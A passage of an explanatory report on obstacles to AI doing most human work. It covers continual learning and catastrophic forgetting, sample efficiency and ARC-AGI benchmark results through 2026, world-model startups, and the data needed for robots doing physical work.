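Models improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions could be good, but it did not retain what it had learned about his taste after the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him they expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because data on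 each task is easy enough to collect.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem that would be easy to train a model on. Patel thought this missed the point, since human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their job.

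Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the June essay that AI learning differs from human learning in degree. In his view, people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is much like reinforcement learning (RL). AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than poor learning on the job was limiting models on most useful work.

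Patel's evidence was one person's experience with the models of early 2025. In November 2026, he still said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", although it could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But a sponsor's message in the notes to his September episode describes his team using an agent that suggests edits based on a file of his preferences and sends him the best clips. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, but in this one the agent uses written notes to pick clips, which was one of the tasks he had complained about.

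### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks the problem begins with training models to imitate text. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. He argued that without a goal, no action is better than any other. A model trained on text learns what a person would say, but an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. If events turn out differently from what the model would have said, the model doesn't change.

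Patel objected that reinforcement learning gives models a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of a step, but said that a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world from the world itself. Patel then asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for that learning. Sutton had no objection in principle, but said that historically, researchers who start from human knowledge have tended to get locked into it.

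The part about goals is weaker than it was, since developers now train agents in simulated workplaces and score them on what their actions achieved. The part about surprise still applies once the model is in use. A customer's unexpected reply can change what the agent does for the rest of the session, but it does not change the model's weights.

Sutton's alternative is an agent that lives in one continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, so it can check them against what happens and correct them without a teacher. He and David Silver, a former student known for the Go program AlphaGo, wrote about this in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises it as a move from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations.

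Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with another former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learned beforehand will be a rough approximation that it must keep updating. If so, building a training environment for every job would never be enough. Their interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it took to build the simulation and fix it whenever reality differed. His objection is about cost, because an industry can afford to pay those engineers to simulate a job that millions of people do, but not to simulate how one accounts department works.

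### Four substitutes

The simplest way around fixed weights is to keep everything the agent has seen in its context, the text it can read while working. If an employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps six months of work could fit there, but storing it would take a lot of memory. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so about 440,000 tokens take up as much memory as the model's own weights. An hour of video is roughly a million tokens, so an AI video editor with 1,000 hours of footage in its context would need about 320 terabytes.

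Newer designs store context more compactly, and text needs much less room than video. Nathan Lambert used GPT-5 Pro to estimate that everything he had published in his newsletter, Interconnects, came to only 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once in 2025. But a model that can fit the text may still use it poorly. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that performance may degrade when a model handles longer contexts than it was trained on.

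Notes and retrieval need much less memory. The agent writes summaries or stores documents, then searches them when a task seems to need them. This works well for facts that someone can write down, like a client's billing address, but less well for reasons and taste. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out why they made it. Stored examples don't always convey taste either, as Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI showed.

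A company can also fine-tune a model on its own data. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news publication Transformer, notes that each set takes only as much memory as a short phone video. Google lets customers adjust its Gemini models this way. The technique works only for small updates.

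Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) describes the problem as essentially solved for one narrow, repeated task, such as summarising documents. A company collects thousands of examples and retrains the model when conditions change. An employee's job is harder because nobody can list all its tasks in advance, and a manager may give an instruction once and expect the employee to follow it from then on.

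The last substitute is to retrain the shared model often. Cursor, the coding company, does this with Tab, its model for suggesting code edits. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. There is enough data because every user's data trains the same model towards the same objective. Javed complains that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want something else.

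### Why new learning damages old skills

Training a model on new material, such as one person's corrections, can destroy old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a network has only two weights. In task A, it adds the two weights together, and the right answer is 2. In task B, it outputs the first weight alone, and the right answer is 3.

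| | Weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning B | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B alone | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on A and B together | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network can learn both skills, but training on B alone ruins A because nothing in B's examples shows that the second weight needs to change. Mixing in old examples fixes this. Developers do the same with real models, though a general model has too many old skills to rehearse after each working day. Freezing the first weight would also protect task A, but then the network could never learn task B. Researchers call this the tension between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones.

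In the September 2026 conversation that 张 translates, O'Neill said that when a company keeps making small updates to a model for a single client or task, the model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of updates. This happens with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and with on-policy distillation, which corrects the model's own attempts using a better-informed model's predictions. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

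Millidge added that a base model eventually stops improving if developers keep training it, so they train a new one. He, Schulman and O'Neill expected this retraining cycle to shorten from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point continual learning would be solved.

Baseten, where O'Neill works, draws on a deeper explanation from Millidge. One part of a network might learn to send a certain signal for danger, while another part learns to react to it. If an update changes the signal, the second part no longer responds correctly. On this account, the brain freezes such connections after childhood, and later learning has to work within them. People also specialise, so a surgeon doesn't have to keep up with tax law. Baseten concludes that continual learning gets more expensive the more a model has already learned, and predicts thousands of specialised models in place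 of a few general ones. Baseten has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells the infrastructure for running specialised models, but O'Neill's observation about small updates doesn't depend on the prediction.

### Methods under development

In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose changing the network so that parts of it learn at different speeds. They compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new lasting ones. In a transformer, the attention mechanism responds to every new token but stores nothing permanently, while the layers that store knowledge from training don't change during use.

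Their model, Hope, puts a series of memory blocks between these extremes. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand (these numbers are illustrative). Blocks that update often adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while slower blocks retain knowledge longer. Knowledge can pass between blocks in a loop, so the model can partly recover what one block has lost. Hope also learns how to modify its own update rule.

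The team tested Hope on learning a new language, sorting items into categories that arrive over time, and answering questions about unfamiliar text. They report promising results and call the designs proofs of concept. Baseten doubts the approach because someone has to choose the number of speeds and how fast each one is, without a clear reason for any choice. The tests are also much simpler than holding a job for several months.

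On-policy self-distillation keeps the existing network and changes the training. Suppose an agent has spent a week with a client and learned that she wants the bad news at the top of every report. The method uses two copies of the model:

1. The "teacher" copy has the whole week in its context. The "student" copy doesn't.
2. The student tries a task, such as writing the next report.
3. At each token, a program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens.
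4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Eventually the student should learn to put the bad news first without having read anything about the week. This method doesn't require a program to score reports, and it provides a training signal for every token, which a pass-or-fail score can't. When the student makes an early mistake, the teacher's corrections to the rest of the attempt are of little use. In one variant, the teacher instead rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

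In June 2026, Patel hoped this method would share RL's advantage of changing only what it needs to. That became less likely three months later, when O'Neill reported that on-policy distillation also leads to forgetting after hundreds of updates. The student can also only be as good as the teacher's understanding, so if the agent drew the wrong lesson from the week, training will make the mistake permanent.

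Another approach, test-time training, adjusts the model's weights while it reads. In a version that Baseten describes, the model keeps training to predict the next token of the text it is reading, after earlier training has prepared its weights to benefit from this. The model no longer has to store every token separately, but it gets worse at finding a specific detail in a long text. This may be acceptable when the model is learning a client's taste, but not when it has to remember her account number.

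Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure gives every weight its own learning speed, which the network also learns, so most weights barely change when a new example arrives. A second algorithm, continual backprop, regularly adds new units with random weights, because a network loses the variety it started with as it trains for a long time. Javed says developers couldn't just apply these methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He and Sutton hope to combine the pieces in the next couple of years, but they have yet to show that the cure works in a large model.

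All these proposals are new algorithms within deep learning, by the grading used in this report. Even Sutton's keeps backpropagation and adds to it.

### What companies have deployed

Cursor's Tab and Composer are the clearest examples of models whose weights change because of how people use them. O'Neill says that Cursor evaluates an updated version of Composer every five hours, releases it if it does better on internal tests and otherwise discards it. These updates improve a product that all customers share. As of June 2026, Patel had not seen a deployed model whose weights changed differently for different users.

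For individual users, the large companies have mostly added memory outside the weights, such as ChatGPT's record of past conversations and the session summaries in coding agents. Patel expected that a "dreaming" feature in leaked Claude Code source code would also work this way, with the model writing notes for itself in files. Startups are trying to go further. The founders of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to put a team's knowledge into the weights, so that the model knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

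New versions of the shared models now arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later (Last Week in AI, 2026). This timing doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol in a week, or that it trained it on what users had done with GPT-6 Sol.

### Could memory and faster retraining be enough?

Lambert thinks Patel set the wrong target. Language models reason, though not the way people do, and he expects them to learn continually in their own way too. He calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Hardly anyone has put all the relevant context for their job into a form that a model can read. Once products collect that context, he expects better models with longer contexts to adapt so quickly that nobody can tell this from continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also argues that context and memory can replace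 weight updates for most practical purposes, without a theoretical breakthrough.

Another version of the reply relies on retraining. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which one of its writers summarised in a comment on Patel's essay, developers fine-tune their models every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real work. In the scenario, this clumsy solution is enough until a more elegant one replaces it.

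These replies are strong for knowledge that many employers share, since one update about new tax rules serves every accountant's assistant. They are also strong for work that people already do without long experience of the client, which includes most freelance projects. But retraining every hour wouldn't by itself teach a model how one office works. That office may produce only a few corrections a day, and its owner may not want them in a model that competitors use. Notes can supply some of this knowledge, and Patel and Lambert mainly disagree about how much.

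The tests in the previous two sections can't settle it, because they don't follow an agent through months in the same job. Patel proposed testing whether an AI video editor, after six months, would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a person would. In 2025 he gave even odds of this happening by 2032.

In a more general experiment, several people and several agents would start the same job on the same day. Each month, reviewers who didn't know who had done the work would grade a new set of tasks, some of which depended on things a manager had said months earlier. One group of agents would keep the same weights and rely on notes. Another would switch to the newest model each month and keep its notes, and a third would update its weights from the job. The researchers would also repeat general tests to detect forgetting, and record how much time people spent correcting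 each agent.

How fast each group improved would matter more than where it started. If the agents with notes improved as quickly as the people on tasks that required knowing the firm, Lambert would be right that this is an engineering problem. If only the agents with updated weights kept up, learning on the job would need one of the new algorithms. If the people kept improving faster than all three groups of agents, current methods would still lack some learning ability that every competent employee has.

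## Learning from few examples and coping with the unfamiliar

Even an agent with perfect memory would be a poor employee if it needed ten thousand examples to learn each new thing. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than AI models, and several well-known researchers think more of the same training won't close the gap. But during 2026 the best models came to need no more moves than people to work out puzzle games they had never seen.

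### What a child and a model have seen

A child who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 164 million words, or 220 million tokens, by age 15. The K2 Team pretrained its models on 15.1 trillion tokens, nearly 70,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything the child saw and touched, and the model ends up knowing far more facts. However, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, that a 15-year-old somehow knows things more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that AI systems make.

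Driving gives a similar ratio. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of teenage learners with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have had over 130,000 times as much practice. This overstates the gap, since Waymo probably didn't need all those miles and a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move.

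Training that needs a very large number of examples is often affordable, because many customers share the cost. A model that needed a million contracts to learn contract law is still useful to a firm with twenty contracts to review. But sharing the cost doesn't help when the examples don't exist or can't be obtained. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations in medicine, law and engineering keep many of their most valuable documents private.

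Some work also changes too fast for a large record to build up. A regional insurer might introduce a new flood policy, receive 30 claims in the first year and then rewrite it. A good claims handler would understand the new policy after a few cases. An AI system would have to learn it from whatever fits in its context, because nobody would build a training set for 30 claims.

### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

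Sutskever said in the interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

Sutskever's main explanation for why such a model also does so well on hard tests is that developers have to choose what to include in reinforcement learning, and they take ideas from the benchmarks they want to do well on. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so.

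Sutskever also thinks models make poor use of their practice. A model that gets only a single score at the end of a long attempt learns nothing until then, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. In reinforcement learning, a value function provides this kind of early signal by estimating how well an attempt is going. Sutskever suspects that emotions do part of this job in people. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. However, he expects value functions only to speed up learning, and considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem.

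Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He argued that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform everything, so the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him, because a student with 10,000 hours of practice should be good at that kind of problem. But they show that such a student can get much further than his analogy suggests. To test his claim about generalisation, researchers need tasks that a model could not have practised.

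### Predicting words and predicting the world

Yann LeCun objects to training models to predict text because he thinks text can't teach them how the world responds to actions. He also rejects predicting video pixel by pixel as a solution, because much of the detail is unpredictable. People can predict that a cup falling off a table will break, but not where each piece will land.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next. One version works like this:

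1. Software hides part of a video clip, such as the moment when the cup lands.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A second encoder does the same with the hidden part.
3. A third network, the predictor, uses the first embedding to predict the second.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted embedding and the real one.

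No step reconstructs the pixels, so the encoders can leave out unpredictable details. But they could also produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. One common way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

For planning, the predictor also receives a proposed action. The system can then predict the results of many possible actions and choose the one whose result comes closest to its goal. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of this system, moved objects it had never seen before.

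Evidence is mixed on whether sequence prediction can produce a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and its internal activity came to represent the board. In a later study, a model learned to give almost perfect driving directions for New York, but the street map that researchers recovered from it contained impossible routes. A model can therefore predict well with an inaccurate map, but it would be likely to make mistakes when a closed street forced a detour.

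### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by its skill at particular tasks. With enough training games, a developer can produce almost any level of skill at Go, so that skill alone doesn't show how well the system learns. Chollet created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency.

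Each puzzle described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two tries at applying it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires more than the basic concepts that children usually have by the age of four, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

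ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules combine several steps. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. At least two members of the public solved each of the new puzzles.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | search through simple programs | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | 1 | network trained further on each puzzle | 53.5% | – |
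| November 2025 | 2 | contest winner, a small model | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop | 54% | about $30 |
| December 2026 | 2 | contest winner | 91.25% | – |

The contest results up to 2025 come from Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize (2025) also gives the two commercial results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen is the latest winner and that three other teams also passed 85%.

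Larger pretraining runs explain little of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that even the newest models in March 2026 did badly on the benchmark's first version when they had to answer without reasoning. The improvement came from two methods, test-time training and trained reasoning. Test-time training adjusts a network's weights on the puzzle's few examples before it answers. Trained reasoning, the new algorithm behind OpenAI's o1 and o3, lets models consider and reject possible rules. Refinement loops brought further gains by testing each proposed rule on the examples and revising it. One such loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

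Very small systems can also solve some of the puzzles. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, solved 20% of the first version after training only on the puzzle it was solving. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on public puzzles from the second version without a neural network, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. These results show that learning from three examples doesn't require training on trillions of tokens. However, these systems can't write a letter to a customer, and all three scored far below the leading ones.

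Familiarity may have helped the large models. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the puzzles arrived as grids of numbers, and the instructions didn't mention colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, which strongly suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions.

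Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that reasoning models are reliable only where their training covered the subject well and the answers can be checked. They argued that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. They thought engineering could fix the remaining errors on these puzzles, but that solving them efficiently still required "fundamental science and new ideas".

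Eleven months later, contestants had raised the winning score from 24% to 91% with systems that run offline. One competitor, Frieder (2026), scored 87% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics cards and an open language model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, he attributes his results to many complementary choices in design, training and use, which sounds more like good engineering than fundamental science.

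### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each level builds on the previous ones. The foundation kept most of the games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

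Ten people tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them finished. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. AI systems earn points for using few actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, although the foundation stops a run at five times the human median. Later levels count for more.

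The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a May study of 160 games, reports that the models often understood what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Sometimes they abandoned a correct theory or kept a wrong one. These results looked like good evidence for the critics.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
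|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

(Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the July score, and Faisal gives those for December.)

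In the standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a setup that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. So part of what had looked like an inability to learn was poor memory within a session, which better software could fix.

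Some such software helps on certain games but not others. Before the launch, a team at Duke University wrote a system with three of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a fourth game, but the score stayed at 0% on a fifth. By contrast, the setup with which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% uses general features that OpenAI built for any long task.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in this setup it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to use fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. The model recorded each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added combat rules and a model of the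 patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

Older game-playing systems couldn't do this. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. Astra learned the ARC games in context, without any change to its weights. LeCun's objection is weaker for worlds like these, since a language model evidently built usable models of them. However, Astra's training included much more than predicting text, and a grid with fixed rules is far simpler than a kitchen.

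The comparison is a little unfair to the human testers. They earned $5 for each game they solved, so they had good reason to hurry and little reason to save moves. The model could think between moves without penalty, but that thinking was expensive. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, averaged over the 55 games in that part of the test, while a tester who solved a game earned about $18 for it, including a share of the session fee.

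GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished *Pokémon FireRed*, but players have published complete guides to that game. The ARC games are better evidence of learning, though developers could have trained their models on similar games. The ARC games also don't test real-time play, and the projects that agents still failed in the Remote Labor Index included testing a running game.

### How much of a job is new?

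Defenders of current methods make two replies. The first is that a model trained on almost everything rarely meets anything truly new. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in every subject. The Gemini result supports this idea, though it reflects less well on the model's ability to learn. Chollet would say that a model that recognises a puzzle has learned less from it, but an employer wouldn't care as long as the firm's work resembles what the model has seen.

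The second reply is that models do learn from few examples once the examples are in their context. GPT-3 showed some of this ability, and the ARC games are the strongest evidence so far. If the private games weren't really new to a model that had read about thousands of other games, that would support the first reply, and the critics would still need to explain how a poor generaliser beat people at games made to be unfamiliar.

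Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, adds in Transformer's article that people may not be better learners in general. Evolution may have given them a head start on things that matter to them, such as faces and social decisions. If so, a model could learn puzzle games efficiently and still be slow to understand a difficult customer.

Results from office work show where these replies fail. GPT-6 Astra, which learned the games efficiently, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for staff work a few weeks later, and Fable 5.1 didn't learn Epoch's house style from Epoch's graphics. In the ARC games, every action has a visible effect, the rules never change, and a level ends when the player wins. A model given a folder of good charts gets no such feedback on which features make them good or whether a new chart is good enough.

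That fits Chollet's second condition, that something must be able to check the answer, better than it fits a general inability to learn from few examples. For the insurer with 30 flood claims, much depends on how soon the system gets feedback on a wrong decision. If a supervisor reviews each decision the same day, the task is a bit like a game. If the only feedback is a lawsuit two years later, a model will struggle to learn from it. A new employee will struggle too, but can at least ask colleagues and draw on a lifetime of dealing with people.

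The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### The companies betting on alternatives

Investors have given the critics a lot of money. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* notes that little else is known about it. Transformer's article describes several others as they stood in mid-2026:

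- AMI Labs, which LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised over $1 billion to build world models. It had no plans to generate revenue.
- Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, also raised over $1 billion. Silver wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience, as his AlphaZero did when it mastered chess without studying human games. The company had no product.
- World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion at a reported value of $5 billion. It had an interactive video generator, but the company itself wrote that such systems show what a viewer would see, "not what is".
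- Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million to combine language models with explicit graphs of concepts, which it hopes will let them invent new ideas. Its system proposed a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar.

The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. These models need far more data, and video of people doing ordinary tasks is harder to collect than text, so startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

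As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from companies that train large language models. That is only weak evidence against these startups' ideas, since most of them are so young. The larger companies are also hedging against the possibility that current methods fall short. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has said there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

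## Physical work and robots

An AI system that could do every job done on a computer still could not cook a meal or mend a roof. A large share of paid work requires manual work, or at least someone on site, and the size of that share alone could determine whether machines can do "most" human work.

### How much work is physical

About 35% of US working hours require physical ability, according to the McKinsey report *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025). About 40% of workers, including drivers, cooks and healthcare aides, spend more than half their working hours on physical tasks.

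The physical share looks bigger if we count whole jobs. Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified US occupations in *How many jobs can be done at home?* and found that 37% of jobs, which paid 46% of all wages, could be done entirely from home. Worldwide, about 18% of workers could work from home, according to a 2020 estimate in VoxEU that combined experts' judgements with each country's mix of occupations. For each measure, the table shows roughly the most that AI could do without robots.

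| Measure | Upper limit without robots |
|---|---|
| US working hours | 65% |
| US wages, counting only fully remote jobs | 46% |
| US jobs, counting only fully remote ones | 37% |
| Workers worldwide, counting those who could work from home | 18% |

The share of work that can be done from home is an imperfect measure of how much work doesn't need a body. For example, poor internet access lowers the estimates for poor countries, but it wouldn't stop an AI system in a data centre. Still, estimates based on the mix of occupations alone put the share at only 13% in developing economies and 23% in advanced ones.

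Measured by hours, software could do most US work. But about a third of the non-physical hours draw on social and emotional skills, and if AI couldn't do that work either, it could do at most about 43% of US hours. By the other measures, AI without robots could do less than half of the work. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing machines, including some that have worked only in laboratories, could do physical tasks that fill 13% of US hours, a little more than a third of all physical work.

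### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving around. The usual explanation is that our ancestors had many millions of years to evolve to see and grasp well, so these skills feel effortless even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we are bad at it.

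People are also mostly unaware of how they do the things they do best. A programmer can write down the rules of algebra but not the rules for picking up an egg. Neural networks learn from examples instead of rules, but examples of movement are scarce because people have written down far more of their reasoning than of their movements.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He thinks it mainly describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't be used to predict what will be hard for AI next. The paradox by itself is therefore a poor argument against robots, and how robots perform is better evidence.

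### From language model to robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies the language-model recipe to movement:

1. The model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. A pretrained language model that can also process images works out what the instruction means in this scene.
3. A further part of the network outputs the next movements of the robot's joints and gripper.
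4. The robot makes the movements, the cameras take new images, and the loop repeats.

The start-up Physical Intelligence builds some of the best-known VLAs. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that its π0.7 model combines Google's Gemma 3 language model, which has four billion weights, with a network of 860 million weights that generates the motions. The language model can already identify cups and sinks, but developers still have to train the system to move, which takes a different kind of data.

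The most relevant data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while software records the images and commands, but this data is slow to collect. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a project in which 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to record 76,000 examples. It also cites an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest teleoperation datasets contain about a year of robot experience. By comparison, a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train vision-language models.

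Other sources are cheaper but leave something out:

- **Handheld grippers** cost a few hundred dollars. With one design, three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. The recordings contain no arm movements, and no forces unless the gripper has touch sensors.
- **Video from a head-mounted camera** is cheaper still. In one study, an hour of it yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from teleoperation. Video doesn't record forces either, and human hands differ from robot grippers.
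- **Simulation** produced the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours for Nvidia's GR00T N1 model. However, a program calculates what happens when the robot touches something, and the calculation may be wrong.

Datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg's estimate. In 2025, the company Generalist AI reported training on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours. 270,000 hours is 31 years of continuous manipulation, which reduces the gap from 100,000-fold to about 3,000-fold.

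Paying people to record data could close much of the remaining data gap. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, and recording that much with handheld grippers would cost about $17.5 billion at, say, $20 an hour. The largest AI companies could afford this, but nobody knows whether robots need that much data or whether data that doesn't record forces would be good enough.

### Does more robot data help?

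*Physical AI* cites a review of 327 papers, which found that performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports a controlled example, in which a model was trained on five datasets of between 200 and 3,000 hours, then tested on real robots in unfamiliar conditions. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting actions by roughly the same amount, and success on the robots also improved.

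The variety of a robot's training data matters more than the amount. *Physical AI* describes a study in which robots handled new places and objects better when they had trained with more places and objects. Beyond a certain point, extra demonstrations in the same places didn't help. Four people used this finding to collect enough data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in new surroundings.

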